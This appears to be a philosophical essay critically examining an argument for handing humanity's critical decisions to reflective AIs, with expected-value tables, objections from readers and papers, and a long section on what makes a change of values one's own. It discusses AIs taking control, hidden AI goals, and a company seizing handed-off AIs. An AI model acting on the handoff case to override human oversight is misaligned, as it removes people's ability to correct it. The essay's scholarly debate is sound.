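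This is probably the best argument in the essay, since it would apply even if AIs were only slightly better philosophers than we are, as long as they acted on their conclusions. But people would also resist an AI's worst mistakes, so removing their veto removes a safeguard as well as an obstacle. The essay compares the human veto to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, but ethics lacks the agreed standard of success that chess has.

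His last argument for reflective AIs is that values will change greatly in any case. He describes four long-run futures:

1. Humans stay in charge, which he thinks unlikely to last, and their values drift.
2. AIs lock in something close to current values.
3. AIs take control without anyone steering their values, and the values that spread most efficiently win.
4. Reflective AIs take control and look for what is good.

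Only the second keeps the future morally familiar, and it does so by locking values in. He concludes that strangeness is no special objection to the fourth. That is true if the objection is only to how far values move. But the grandson and the stranger in the example of the devout grandmother had moved equally far from her creed, and whether the difference between them matters depends on the constitutive claim.

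### Six conditions

Bentham's Bulldog would hand over most critical decisions only after the AIs had met six conditions.

1. Alignment: there is strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden goals. They might have behaved well in important situations where they could have misbehaved, or researchers might have tools that reveal their motives.
2. Philosophical aptitude: they want to find the moral truth and are good at looking for it. Professional philosophers could judge this, with the help of specially designed tests.
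3. No lock-in: they stay willing to revise their values, unless they have strong reason to think they have found the right ones.
4. Coherence: their preferences are fairly stable and change only for good reasons. He says that current AIs fail this condition.
5. Intelligence: they are clever enough for the decisions they would make, and immensely cleverer than humans before they make most of them.
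6. Testing: they have done well with smaller responsibilities, such as running a company, and humans have spent some time making high-stakes decisions in consultation with them.

The conditions make his proposal much more cautious than the essay's title suggests, but some are weaker than they look. Testing takes time, and there may be little of it if the argument from speed is right. The rule against lock-in exempts AIs with strong reason to think they are right, so it gives little protection against an AI that is wrong but very sure of itself.

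Alignment and philosophical aptitude may also conflict. A commenter at Forethought asked why an AI aligned with human values would adopt a moral truth that differed from them, and whether it would then be misaligned. The answer depends on what the AI is aligned to. The essay quotes with approval a document on Claude's character, in which Anthropic hopes that Claude will follow the true universal ethics if there is one, and otherwise whatever consensus humanity's moral traditions would grow into. If neither exists, Claude should follow the ideals in the document itself, refined by reflection. An AI that followed these instructions could give up a human value for a moral truth and still be aligned, so alignment in this sense does not guarantee that an AI will serve people's present values.

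Another reader asked how anyone could trust the moral judgement of an AI that has no body and does not risk extinction. Bentham's Bulldog replied that his claim is conditional, so if AIs cannot reason well about morality, we should not hand decisions to them. This reply is consistent, but it doesn't settle the hard question of whether the conditions hold.

The most serious objection in the comments is that states and companies can rewrite an AI's whole character, which nobody can yet do to a human. Bentham's Bulldog answered that AIs controlled by a corporation presumably would not be virtuous, and that if the corporation did make them virtuous, it isn't clear why their decisions would be bad. The reader who raised the objection replied that a company could build virtuous AIs, wait for the handoff, and then seize control of them, and with them every institution at once.

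The reader added that, given enough time, the chance of this approaches certainty. That is true if the yearly risk stays constant. A risk of one in a thousand each year adds up to about 63 percent over a thousand years, but a risk that falls fast enough might never add up to much. The essay proposes an international project to build the AIs and a rule that models from rival companies must agree on any plan. Both would make capture harder at the moment of handoff, but the reader was worried about every year afterwards.

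### What the estimates imply

Bentham's Bulldog compares three possible worlds. In the *optimal world*, AIs use all available resources according to the right values. In the *compromise world*, they follow a compromise among reasonable moral views. In the *unguided world*, as in the present one, nobody steers the world as a whole toward a moral goal. He guesses that a handoff done correctly would lead to the optimal world if moral realism is true and the compromise world if it is false. Without a handoff, he guesses, we would get the unguided world. He also guesses that the compromise world has less than 10 percent of the optimal world's value, and the unguided world less than 10 percent of the compromise world's.

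He argues that the drops are so steep because small moral disagreements become enormous at the scale of a whole galaxy. *Totalism* is the view that a population is better the more welfare it contains in total. *Critical-level* theories count an extra life as an improvement only if its welfare is above some level. Suppose the level is 10, and the same resources could support either a billion lives at welfare 5 or ten million lives at welfare 20. Totalists value the first option at 5 billion and the second at 200 million, 4 percent as much. Critical-level theorists count how far each life is above or below 10, so they value the first at minus 5 billion and the second at plus 100 million.

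To see what the guesses imply, let the three worlds be worth 100, 10 and 1. Let *s* be the value of a successful handoff, *f* the value of a failed one and *h* the value of the human-run world. If the chance of success is *p*, handing off has the higher expected value when

*p* > (*h* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

If failure is worth 0, the handoff is the better choice at any chance of success above 1 percent. If failure is worth minus 100, as bad as success is good, the chance has to be above 50.5 percent. The size of the drops between worlds matters just as much. If each step down reduced the value by 20 percent instead of 90, the worlds would be worth 100, 80 and 64, and the threshold would be 64 percent even with failure at 0.

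| Value of success | Value of human-run world | Value of failure | Handoff pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 1% |
| 100 | 1 | −100 | 50.5% |
| 100 | 64 | 0 | 64% |
| 100 | 64 | −100 | 82% |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 10% |
| 10 | 1 | −100 | 91.8% |

The last two rows cover the case in which there are no moral truths, so that success reaches only the compromise world.

The conclusion therefore depends mainly on how steeply value falls from one world to the next and how bad a failed handoff would be. Virtue, competence and speed affect only the chance of success, which hardly matters in the first row. Even someone who thinks AIs will be mediocre philosophers should hand over the future if value falls by nine tenths at each of two steps and a failed handoff would do no harm.

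But the essay's own example makes it hard to hold both of those assumptions. If critical-level theorists are right and the AIs are convinced totalists, the AIs will fill space with lives at welfare 5, which will be worse than an empty universe. The great differences between moral theories make the optimal world so valuable, but they also make it dangerous to optimize for the wrong theory.

Well-meaning AIs might fail to find the truth without causing a catastrophe, and run things about as well as humans would. If such outcomes are worth the same as the human-run world, they don't affect the comparison. With the worlds valued at 100, 10 and 1 and catastrophe at minus 100, the handoff is then the better choice if the optimal world is slightly more likely than catastrophe. With the smaller drops in value between worlds, the optimal world has to be more than four and a half times as likely as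 catastrophe.

In a sequel, *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog puts the chance that we could in principle build AIs that find the right moral answers at perhaps 60 percent. That is above the 50.5 percent threshold, but it is only the chance that such AIs are possible. People would also have to build them, recognize them and give them power. If people had an 80 percent chance of doing all that, the overall chance would be 48 percent, which is below the threshold. He would reply that AIs which miss the truth will probably still get closer to it than humans do. He could add that a human-run future is risky too. If it had a 10 percent chance of ending at minus 100, its expected value would be about minus 9, and the threshold would fall to about 45.5 percent.

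The steep drops build on Forethought's *Better Futures*, which gives an example that shows how much they matter. Suppose humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving, and surviving leads to a future 10 percent as good as it could be. Removing all risk to survival would add 2 percent of the best future's value, while making the futures in which we survive as good as possible would add 72 percent. But if those futures were already 80 percent as good as they could be, either change would add 16 percent. The case for taking large risks to reach a near-perfect future therefore depends heavily on believing that an ordinary good one is worth very little by comparison.

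The human-run world that scores 1 could still be wonderful. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* notes that a world free of all present harm and pain might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible, and all its joy would still be real. Yet the calculation favors giving up such a world for a 2 percent chance of success and a 98 percent chance of ending with nothing of value. Anyone who finds that reckless is rejecting the transfer argument's first premise, that only the amount of value matters, or at least the practice of multiplying it by small probabilities.

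### If there are moral truths

People might dislike what the AIs decide, even if the AIs are right. Someone can care about particular things, such as forests, without caring about whatever turns out to be good. Such an environmentalist may not want to hear that the best use for a forest is to cut it down. Bentham's Bulldog has several replies, and the main one is a dilemma.

1. Either there are moral truths that we have deep reason to follow, or there are not.
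2. If there are, we should follow them, even where they look alien.
3. If there are not, reflective AIs will merely work out an upgraded compromise among human values.
4. So in neither case should we fear the AIs' conclusions.

He supports the second premise with the example of a drink that you want but would refuse if you knew it was poisoned. Since more knowledge would change your mind, you already have a reason not to drink. The example has a weakness, noted in an AI-written critique that a reader posted at Forethought. Learning about the poison changes what you do, but you wanted to stay alive all along. Moral reflection might change what you want *for its own sake*, and the example doesn't show that you should defer about that. A realist can answer that goals, like beliefs about drinks, may be mistaken. That is a good answer if realism is true, but it makes the argument depend on realism,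 with the poison example serving only as an illustration.

Even if moral realism is true, it helps the case for handing over decisions only if the AIs find the moral truths and act on them. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that this would happen almost automatically, since a genuine moral agent would follow objective values whatever its designers wanted. That assumes a lot about what counts as a genuine moral agent, because an AI could presumably know what is right and not care.

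Oxford University Press' *What might superintelligences value?* traces the disagreement to the eighteenth century. Followers of David Hume hold that reason tells us how to get what we want but cannot criticize our basic desires, so a superintelligence could want anything. Followers of Immanuel Kant, on this account, expect the desires of rational beings to converge as their knowledge grows. Convergence could still be bad for us, since superintelligences might all agree that humans do not matter.

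*Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) raises a more specific doubt. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that someone slipped you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you are no longer justified in holding it, because the pill would have made you believe it whether or not it was true. An *evolutionary debunking argument* applies the same reasoning to our values. Natural selection shaped them by favouring whatever helped our ancestors reproduce. There is no obvious reason why knowing moral truths would have helped, so it would be a coincidence if our values matched them.

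An AI that learns its moral intuitions from human writing would take on the same possibly mistaken values that humans have. Careful reasoning might then make those values more consistent without making them truer, a risk that Bentham's Bulldog himself mentions in the sequel. Engineers can't avoid this problem by telling the AI to act on the true moral theory, whatever it is. Dale and Saad note that choosing to give this instruction is itself a value judgement, and the most ambitious debunking arguments undermine all value judgements.

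Such sweeping arguments don't settle the matter, though, because if no value judgement has any support, then neither does the judgement that humans should stay in charge. Dale and Saad consider them arguably the least plausible versions and take narrower ones more seriously, some of which support Bentham's Bulldog's position. For example, if people discount animals and digital minds because of instincts that evolved for life in small tribes, then their reluctance to follow an AI's advice about those beings deserves less respect.

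Bentham's Bulldog answers the general doubt by pointing to human success. We did not evolve to do philosophy either, yet we know that the universe is not five minutes old and that stars go on existing when we can no longer see them. So a mind built for other purposes can discover things that it cannot directly check. A reader at Forethought objected that we trust the claim about stars because physics supports it, and physics rests on a vast number of observations. It is hard to name observations that support a theory of population ethics in the same way. The examples show that minds like ours can go beyond what they observe, but a debunker can accept this and still deny that we have done so in ethics.

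The sequel describes two ways to train AIs to be better philosophers. In one, the *escalating ladder*, human philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, the best AIs grade the next generation, and so on. This works only if each generation can recognize philosophy better than its own. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Bentham's Bulldog for a podcast from Forethought, doubted that AIs can judge one another well enough. The risk of error would also compound. If each generation had an independent 95 percent chance of choosing well, the chance that ten in a row did so would be about 60 percent.

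The other plan comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would build several superintelligences that reason differently, some relying more on intuition, for example, and others more on simplicity. They would test them on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts, and then trust the best performer on ethics. But the habits that make a good forecaster may not make a good moral philosopher. When a reader raised this objection, Bentham's Bulldog agreed to add a test on philosophical questions where we are already confident of the answer. This would catch some bad reasoners, but in ethics it would also favour AIs that share the mistakes we are confident about.

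Even an AI that had found the truth would have to convince us of it. *Doing good best* observes that if we don't know the truth about something, we cannot predict what an AI able to discover it would find, and we probably could not check its answer. *The Specification Trap* (2025) similarly argues that, in training, we can believe in moral facts without knowing what they are, or how to tell whether a system has tracked them instead of a biased sample of human behaviour. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) argues that a difference between an AI's ethics and ours would not be evidence that morality is relative, because either side could be badly mistaken. But we couldn't tell from the disagreement alone which side was mistaken.

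Dale and Saad conclude that AIs should err on the side of changing their values too little, which goes against the spirit of the handoff essay. An AI that changes its values in response to good arguments may also change them in response to bad ones. It might learn to give up prejudices because they come from tribal instinct, and then stop valuing friends and family for the same reason. It might even look for arguments that would push its values in a direction it already preferred. Dale and Saad favor caution because responding wrongly to an argument could make a safe AI dangerous, while responding correctly will not make a dangerous one safe.

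Dale and Saad propose a parliament of AIs with very different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. They suggest testing it by giving the members fabricated evidence that we believe early death is bad only because of an evolutionary accident, then having them vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget. If the parliament required consensus, a single no vote would save the person. The same rule would also block most of the unpopular reforms that Bentham's Bulldog wants AIs to carry out, because some member would usually object. Dale and Saad accept the delays because they assume waiting is usually safer than acting, while Bentham's Bulldog thinks waiting leaves the errors in place and that some threats require prompt action.

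### If there are no moral truths

If there are no moral truths, Bentham's Bulldog would have the AIs follow a moral parliament of the theories that humans would hold after ideal reflection. In his example, 50 percent of people would be totalists and 20 percent critical-level theorists. The other 30 percent would hold a *person-affecting view*, on which there is no moral reason to create extra happy people. These shares, which he doesn't present as a forecast, show how much can depend on details. If the parliament decides by simple majority, the other groups can't outvote the totalists. If a slightly different kind of reflection gave the totalists 45 percent, the other two groups together could stop them from filling space with lives that are only just worth living.

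So the result depends on what counts as ideal reflection, and people could reflect in many ways. They could learn more facts, make their beliefs more consistent, or meditate for a century, and the order in which they met the arguments might matter. *How long is the long reflection?* (Stefan Torges, Forethought, 2026), the nearest thing to a published reply to the essay, argues that none of these procedures is privileged. An AI that simulated several of them might report that you would come to value a certain crystal structure, see the world as already perfect, or want everything you love replaced by computers full of happy minds, and you would have to decide which report to trust.

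A rule for choosing between procedures would not help much. *The Specification Trap* notes that preferences about how to settle conflicts between values are values too, and people disagree about them as well. *Justice After Identity* (2026) adds that a single moderate answer can hide the separate clusters that human moral judgements form, based on incompatible values. People in every cluster might prefer a compromise to the unguided world, as Bentham's Bulldog expects, but which compromise they get would still depend on choices that facts about human values do not settle.

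Someone also has to decide whose reflection counts. Dale and Saad imagine designers who exclude digital minds, then learn that they did so because of a bias irrelevant to whether such minds matter. Fairness would then be a reason to include those minds. Bentham's Bulldog cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that there could be a quadrillion digital minds for every human. If each had an equal say, the outcome would hardly be an upgrade of *human* values. It might still be just, but under the dilemma's third premise the results were supposed to be ours.

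Some readers at Forethought doubted that an AI could learn what people value. One, who had voted for Brexit, complained that others always explain that vote incorrectly, and saw no way for a superintelligence to do better with the same data. Another thought that a comprehensive census of values could solve the problem. A census would help, but it would record what people value now, while the proposal relies on what they would value after much more thought.

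Bentham's Bulldog also considers people who dislike where consistent reasoning leads. Someone might reject the *repugnant conclusion*, that an enormous population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller and very happy one, even if every alternative meant holding inconsistent beliefs. He replies that if rationality requires consistency, this person should accept the conclusion, and if it doesn't, AIs that are good at philosophy will see nothing special in consistency and won't push for it. But if consistency is only a matter of taste, an AI's skill at philosophy doesn't determine how strongly it will prefer consistency. AIs that had learned to reason from mathematics and programming might care about consistency more than people do.

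Debunking can still threaten moral beliefs if moral realism is false. Dale and Saad consider the view that moral facts are whatever a process of fully informed reflection would settle on. If you believe that wasting food is always wrong, and informed reflection would lead you to drop that belief once you learned its evolutionary origin, then evidence about that origin is evidence against the belief. On this view, AIs might discard much of what people now value, even though no independent moral truth would justify the loss.

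To resolve the dilemma, we would also need to know whether moral truths exist. Bentham's Bulldog would ask the AIs, once we were confident of their philosophical ability. If they wrongly announced that they had found moral truths, humans would accept an alien future for the sake of something that did not exist. On Forethought's podcast, he leaned towards telling AIs to do what is objectively good rather than what humans would want on reflection, and said he expected the two to converge. But the choice of instruction matters much only if the two differ, and then the one he prefers would produce a future that humans would reject even after ideal reflection.

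Torges also separates learning from *becoming*, which means turning into someone with different values. AIs can speed up learning because we can take their word for a fact. But being told that you would give up your wish for revenge after enough thought doesn't make you stop wanting revenge. He thinks this applies even if there are moral truths, since on most views hearing a truth is not enough to make a person care about it. A person can still hand the decision to an AI, but must then choose among an AI that serves their present values, one that serves the values they would come to have, and one that follows the moral facts.

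Deferring may still be reasonable in some cases. An addict may sign into a clinic because they trust the judgement they would have after a year without the drug. But the addict already wants to stop, and knows people who have recovered and are glad they did. We have no similar testimony from anyone who has reflected for thousands of years.

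## What makes a change of values the valuer's own

An addict who signs into a clinic hopes to come out wanting different things, and most people would call that change the addict's own. They would hesitate to say so if a relative had secretly put the same treatment in the addict's coffee. The constitutive claim, the strong form of the continuity argument's second premise, relies on this kind of difference. It holds that a change in people's values is an improvement partly because it comes from their own valuing. At least three ideas could support the claim, and they have different consequences for AI successors.

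- On the *attitude reading*, what is valuable depends on the attitudes of actual valuers.
- On the *activity reading*, a change improves a person's values only if that person's own activity brings it about.
- On the *revision reading*, having a value partly consists in revising it, so a value that its holder could never revise would not fully be a value.

Suppose a woman called Ines finds classical music dull but suspects that her friends hear something in it that she doesn't. There are three ways her flat could end up with a Schubert lover living in it. She could listen for six years, often falling asleep at concerts, and come to love Schubert. She could take a pill and love Schubert the next day. Or she could die, and a man who has loved Schubert since childhood could take over her flat and her concert subscription.

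### Value as what we would value

David Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, worked out the attitude reading in detail. He defines a value as anything of the right kind that we would tend to value under ideal conditions. To value a thing, in his sense, is to desire to desire it. López de Sa (2006), in *The Case against Evaluative Realism*, gives the example of unwilling smokers, who desire to smoke but don't value smoking, because they wish they didn't desire it. Conditions are ideal when we have the fullest imaginative acquaintance with the thing that we can, so that we know as vividly as possible what it would be like. Lewis uses "we" for the people who are disposed to value the thing just as the speaker is. As Nolan points out in *What Would Lewis Do?* (2021), people who talk about what is valuable may, in the extreme case, be speaking only for themselves.

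Suppose Ines would want to want Schubert's music if she were fully acquainted with it. Then it was already a value for her while it bored her. She comes to love something valuable whether she listens for six years or takes the pill, which works much sooner, and the man who moves into her flat loves it too. If the pill had made her love the sound of a dentist's drill instead, which she would not want to want however well she knew it, her values would have become worse. On the attitude reading, only the end point matters in each case, so that reading alone gives a defender of continuity no reason to prefer the listening to the pill.

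It also leaves open whether the dispositions that count are those Ines had before the pill or those she has afterwards. López de Sa imagines a world where our sense of humour has changed so much that *The Simpsons* no longer tends to amuse us. Intuitively, the show would not be funny in that world, so what is funny changes with our dispositions, and López de Sa thinks that what is good does too. On the rival view, our actual dispositions set the standard, even for worlds where we are disposed differently. Lewis writes that his theory does not quite imply that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed, but that it comes "too close for comfort".

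The continuity argument fits poorly with either view. If what is good changes with the valuers, a powerful AI could make almost any future good by first giving everyone the dispositions to match. Even the dentist's drill would count as good if people were disposed to value it. If what is good depends on our actual dispositions, the AI could not do this, but centuries of human argument could not change what is valuable either. Argument could only teach people more about dispositions they already had, and an AI might learn the same thing faster by studying them.

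On Lewis's theory, an outsider that happened to share our dispositions would belong to "us", even if nobody had taught it anything. An outsider with other dispositions would not, and it might know exactly what is valuable by our standards without being motivated to pursue it. Lewis connects value with motivation only for those who belong to the "we", and only if they are in ideal conditions, desire as they want to desire, and so on. Inheriting our values might make a successor more likely to share our dispositions, but on this theory the inheritance would not matter in itself.

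Michael Smith (1989), in *Dispositional Theories of Value*, worries that values resting on mere dispositions are arbitrary. Someone who loves Leningrad can't reasonably disapprove of a Berliner for loving Berlin. If caring about justice were like that, a just person could dislike the unjust but could not accuse them of a mistake. Smith also says that people who follow etiquette tend to ignore those who don't care about it, as not "one of us". An objection to outsiders would be weak if it rested only on their not being one of us.

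Smith proposes that an act is right if the agent would desire to do it after deliberating by valid principles of reason, which all rational creatures could follow. His example of such a principle is that it is desirable to relieve someone's pain if you can, other things being equal. Smith allows that there may be no such valid principles. If there are, a rational outsider could reach the right values without our help. So on the attitude reading, "we" can mean anything from one speaker to all rational beings, but either way a successor's values need not come from ours.

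Lewis's theory belongs to a broad family of theories called *constitutivism*, which derive standards of value from what something is, such as a valuer or an agent. In *Not a Good Fix*, published in *Erkenntnis*, Klenk and van de Poel ask whether constitutivism can explain how values change. They focus on the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who held that for some kinds of thing, what the thing is determines what makes it a good one. For example, anyone who knows what a toaster is knows that a good one doesn't always burn the toast.

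Klenk and van de Poel's main example is the Junkers G.38, a 1930s airliner that carried up to 34 passengers in luxury. It was an excellent aircraft then but would be a bad one now, because it was deafening and small. People have also come to expect a good aircraft to do little harm to the environment. Klenk and van de Poel think the value itself has changed, not that the experts of the 1930s were mistaken. They also think Thomson cannot explain this change. On Thomson's view, being an aircraft fixes the standards for a good one, whatever anybody wants. New standards would then mean a new kind of thing, and there would be two unchanging values where we seem to see one that changed.

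A defender of continuity faces the same danger, since under the argument's first premise our values change and sometimes improve. If a fixed standard makes values ours, every deep change is a replacement, and our great-grandchildren's values, if they have changed deeply, are as foreign as an outsider's. The objection does not strictly apply to Lewis, because he makes value depend on human attitudes. But the version of his theory that relies on our actual dispositions has the same problem, since it also makes values unable to change. Klenk and van de Poel leave open whether other constitutivists can do better. Whatever makes changed values still ours must be able to last through the change, and an activity like listening or arguing is a better candidate than a standard.

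### Changing oneself and being changed

The activity reading has to deal with a problem that the philosopher L. A. Paul raised about *transformative experiences*. These experiences deeply change a person, including their values, in ways nobody can fully imagine beforehand. Ammann (2023), in *Premise one*, lists becoming a parent, immersion in an unfamiliar culture and coming close to death. Most people go through at least one such experience, and few seem to try hard to avoid them. Yet it is hard to see how anyone could choose one rationally, because the experience will change the values that should guide the choice.

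Suppose Ines now rates an evening walk at 10 and a concert at 2, but would rate the walk at 4 and the concert at 12 if she came to love music. Averaging the two sets of ratings gives each option a 7, but neither her present values nor her later ones give her a reason to average. She also can't be sure of the later ratings, because she doesn't yet know what loving music is like.

Choosing a successor has the same structure. The future an outsider would create may look poor by our values and excellent by its own, and unless moral realism is true, there may be no third standpoint from which to compare the two judgments. Successionists who promise that everyone will approve afterwards are judging by the values held after the handover, while opponents who point out that nobody approves now are judging by the values held before it.

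Agnes Callard thinks the problem looks insoluble because people picture the change as a single decision between an old self and a new one. In *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book of the same name, Thomason explains that for Callard the dramatic moment of saying "let's go for it" is part of a longer process. The person is learning to value the new thing throughout, and what she learns guides her next steps.

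*Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (Callard 2017) adopts the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's account of valuing. On this account, to value something is to believe that it is good, to be emotionally sensitive to it, to see it as giving one reasons to act, and to regard these responses as warranted. Callard believes that opera is valuable but does not value it, and people who know her would be mystified if she went all the way to Germany to hear some. Ines begins with little more than the first component, belief, and her belief is rather faint.

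Callard then distinguishes two ways of changing oneself. On a visit to relatives in Hungary, she decided that refusing their meat dishes made her a bad guest, so she gave up vegetarianism and even set out to enjoy the food. She calls this *self-cultivation*, because a value she already had, hospitality, directed the whole change, and she knew in advance what she would gain. When she tried to become a classicist, she translated thousands of pages and learned Italian so that she could go to Rome to speak Latin, but the only reason she could have given was that she wanted a fulfilling life. She was doing the work to find out what was good about it. She calls this *aspiration*, in which a person works to acquire a new value that she does not yet fully grasp. Aspiration can fail, and she describes her own career as a classicist as "brief and doomed".

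An aspirant needs reasons to act before she can appreciate the value she is acting for. Callard calls reasons that anticipate a value in this way *proleptic reasons*. Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, explains them with Callard's example of a music class, naming two of the students Brad and Jane. Brad wants only a good grade. Jane wants one too, and may bribe herself with chocolate to get through a symphony, but she would refuse any trick that earned the grade without bringing her closer to loving music. Part of her reason appeals to the person she is now, and part belongs to the person she is trying to become.

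Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, Callard counts a change as a person's own work if it responds to what that person takes to be reasons for being in the changed condition. Ines's six years of listening easily pass this test, while a pill that somebody slipped into her tea fails it. If she chose the pill herself, perhaps to have more in common with her friends, she was responding to a reason, but that reason was friendship, and it could equally have led her to take a pill that made her love golf. The choice was hers, and it might count as self-cultivation, but she did not come to love Schubert by finding anything in the music.

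The man who takes over the flat has not changed Ines's values, which ended when she died. This would still be true if she had agreed to die and had picked him as her replacement. Likewise, on the activity reading, if humanity voted to hand power to outsiders, the vote would make the handoff voluntary, but it would not make it a change in our own values or an improvement of them.

If aspiration is real, it also limits what an AI could do for us. An AI that worked out what our present values require would be doing a kind of self-cultivation on our behalf, and might do it well. It could not use the same method to work out what an aspirant will come to love, because she learns that partly from the music. It could perhaps predict where Ines's listening would lead by simulating it, but the prediction would not make her love anything. *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) takes up a related issue about *internalism*,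 roughly the view that people's reasons must be reachable by rational deliberation from what they already care about.

Katsafanas doubts that aspiration needs a special kind of reason. He once hated running, but liked being outdoors and clearing his mind. As running became easier, he noticed things in it that he enjoyed, and he came to love it for its own sake. Ordinary reasons explain every stage. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* argues that Callard's aspirants have no actual desire for what they pursue, only intellectual respect. Most people who come to love music probably start from some tune that already pleases them. A defender of continuity can accept both criticisms, because if new values grow out of small existing pleasures through a person's own efforts, the change is even more clearly that person's own.

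Katsafanas also observes in the review that Callard's aspirants all have models to learn from, since other people already love music or practise medicine. If an AI discovered goods that no human had enjoyed, the AI would be the only model. It might still teach us, as foreign musicians have taught people to hear unfamiliar scales. But if no human could ever appreciate the new goods, no human could aspire to them, and the activity reading implies that they could not become an improvement of ours.

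The activity reading is about one person, but the continuity argument is about humanity over many lifetimes. Nickel (2025), in *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change*, gives an example of what he calls *emergent* value change. Jones, a teenager in the 1990s, discovers the internet and comes to value open access and playful company online. He gives up no earlier value, and his parents, who don't understand computers, don't change theirs. Society's values have changed, though no individual has replaced an old value with a new one. If the change was for the better, a strict activity reading could credit it to Jones but not to the generation before him.

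To apply the reading to humanity, its defenders must therefore count Jones and his parents as participants in one shared activity. That is plausible, because they brought him up and he presumably argued with them. But Callard's account of individuals doesn't establish it, and it allows others to count as participants too. An AI heir that had spent years arguing with people might have a better claim to belong than a human who had lived in isolation.

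### Malleable values and legitimate change

Ammann begins an argument about AI from the same facts of human change. In outline it has three premises.

1. Human values are malleable.
2. Some changes of values are legitimate and others are not.
3. AI systems can affect how people's values change.

The conclusion, which Ammann calls the *value change problem*, is that designers should avoid building AIs that cause illegitimate changes or prevent legitimate ones.

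Ammann distinguishes three forms of malleability. *Replacement* swaps one value for another, as when a meat-eater comes to think that animals matter morally. *Development* adds a value without removing any. *Refinement* changes how a person understands a value they already hold, as when someone who took honesty to mean never saying false things comes to think it also rules out misleading people with true ones. A change is genuine only if it could have gone another way. A child who hates violence could grow up to be a pacifist or could conclude that only a strong state keeps violence down, so the child's hatred of violence does not determine the adult's politics.

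The main argument for malleability is that people have limited minds in an open-ended world. They keep meeting things they have never considered, and eventually form views about them. If these views had all been latent from the start, people would have carried some representation of everything they would ever care about, which is hard to believe.

An opponent can reply that only shallow values change while deeper ones stay fixed. If I want a yellow box because I think it contains chocolates, I lose interest when I find it empty, but I still love chocolate. Perhaps someone who learns to love poetry has likewise only found a new source of pleasure. That may be true of some people, but a person who valued only the pleasure should be willing to swap poetry for anything equally pleasant, and many readers of poetry would refuse.

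The case for the second premise compares three ways of coming to love jazz. Daniel has an inkling that he is missing something, so he goes to concerts and listens attentively until he hears it. Elsa joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make her love it. Both end up with the same love, so the difference must lie in how they acquired it. Ammann argues that the difference is self-determination, which includes being able to slow, stop or redirect the process. Finley's case falls between the other two. A recommendation system keeps showing him jazz videos, and within weeks he is obsessed. Nobody forced him, but he had no inkling to follow, and the company built the system to make money.

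This criterion explains the objection to the pill better than the fact that it is a chemical. If Ines's pill worked over three years, only while she was listening, and she could stop taking it whenever she liked, it would resemble an antidepressant. People who recover their interest in life with antidepressants do not usually regard that interest as someone else's. The criterion is harder to apply to parenthood, because parents can't stop the change halfway. But they can still decide a great deal about what sort of parents to become, so they keep some power to redirect it.

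Whether a change of values is legitimate is a separate question from whether it improves them. Daniel could have worked his way into a hateful ideology as freely and attentively as he did into jazz, and a cult could teach someone kindness. So Ammann's criterion can show that Elsa's change was not properly her own, but not that it failed to improve her values. Callard doesn't show this either, because she assumes that the changes she discusses are for the better. The second premise of the continuity argument therefore also needs the claim that a change in which people had no part cannot improve *their* values, even if it leaves them with better ones.

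### Values that their holders revise

The revision reading offers a way to take that step. Scheffler's fourth component of valuing is a tendency to regard one's caring as warranted, and someone who regards a response as warranted can in principle discover that it isn't. In *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, Svavarsdóttir (2020) describes a person who cares about having very clean and neat surroundings but doubts that this has great value. Svavarsdóttir uses the case against Lewis, but it also shows that people can ask whether something deserves the care they already give it. On the revision reading, a being that could never ask this would have drives but no values.

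*Ah Motiva 2*, an essay on how values relate to new experience, adds that human values are spread across several parts of the mind. A friendship includes noticing the friend in the street sooner than one would notice an acquaintance, and having habits and skills that work better in the friend's company. If that knowledge disappeared and only a burst of warmth remained, the warmth might soon fade.

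The pill is harder to imagine than it first seemed, because a love of Schubert includes remembered performances, a sense of what is coming next and a preference for one pianist over another. The pill must either fabricate all of this or give Ines no more than a thrill when the music starts. If it gives her only a thrill, she may, from Tuesday onwards, listen more closely, tire of some pieces, and defend an opinion before dropping it. She will then come to have the value through her own activity, even though a pill prompted it. If instead the pill makes her devotion immune to anything she could ever hear or think, she has something closer to a compulsion. On the activity reading, whether the love is her own depends on how it began, while on the revision reading it also depends on whether she can now revise it.

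The man in her flat passes this test because he has been revising his opinions about Schubert for decades. His value is real, and it is his and not hers. An outsider that reflects on its values would also pass, so the revision reading gives no grounds for dismissing outsiders as mere machines with goals. This reading counts most heavily against the copy, which keeps the opinions people held at some moment and cannot revise them. On this reading, a copy preserves the content of our values but does not itself have them.

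*Ah Motiva 2* gives the example of people who value parliamentary government. They want a parliament to decide on budgets and laws, including questions nobody has thought of yet, and are not committed to a particular outcome. The essay calls this a *process value*. A defender of continuity presumably has one too, since the argument for continuity is meant to protect a way of reaching values rather than a list of them. But the essay warns that a process value survives only if it can take in what is new. If a parliament fails to understand some powerful technology, those who do understand it will take over the parliament's power. Keeping AI out of the valuing process might therefore fail to protect it, because people would also have to understand AI well enough to keep making the decisions themselves.

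Some values seem to be exceptions. A father may be certain that no argument could make him stop loving his daughter, and it would be absurd to conclude that he doesn't value her. The revision reading can allow for him if refinement, in Ammann's sense, counts as revision. He never reconsiders whether to love her, but he learns that love requires different things when she is nineteen than when she was four. If he couldn't learn that, we might wonder whether he cared about her or about an idea of her.

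### Upbringing, imposition, evidence and newcomers

Parents teach children a language, a religion or the lack of one, and many likes and dislikes before the children can object, and adults then use these values to judge everything else. If values had to come entirely from a person's own activity, nobody's values would be their own. The best reply is that the constitutive claim is about changes of values, not the values a person starts with. A newborn has hardly any values to improve, and a good upbringing gives the child both some values and the ability to question them. Callard argues in Aeon's *How the philosophical paradox of aspiration is resolved by a new theory*, a video based on her book, that aspiration makes us responsible for creating ourselves. That can be true of what people later make of their upbringing even though they had no say in it.

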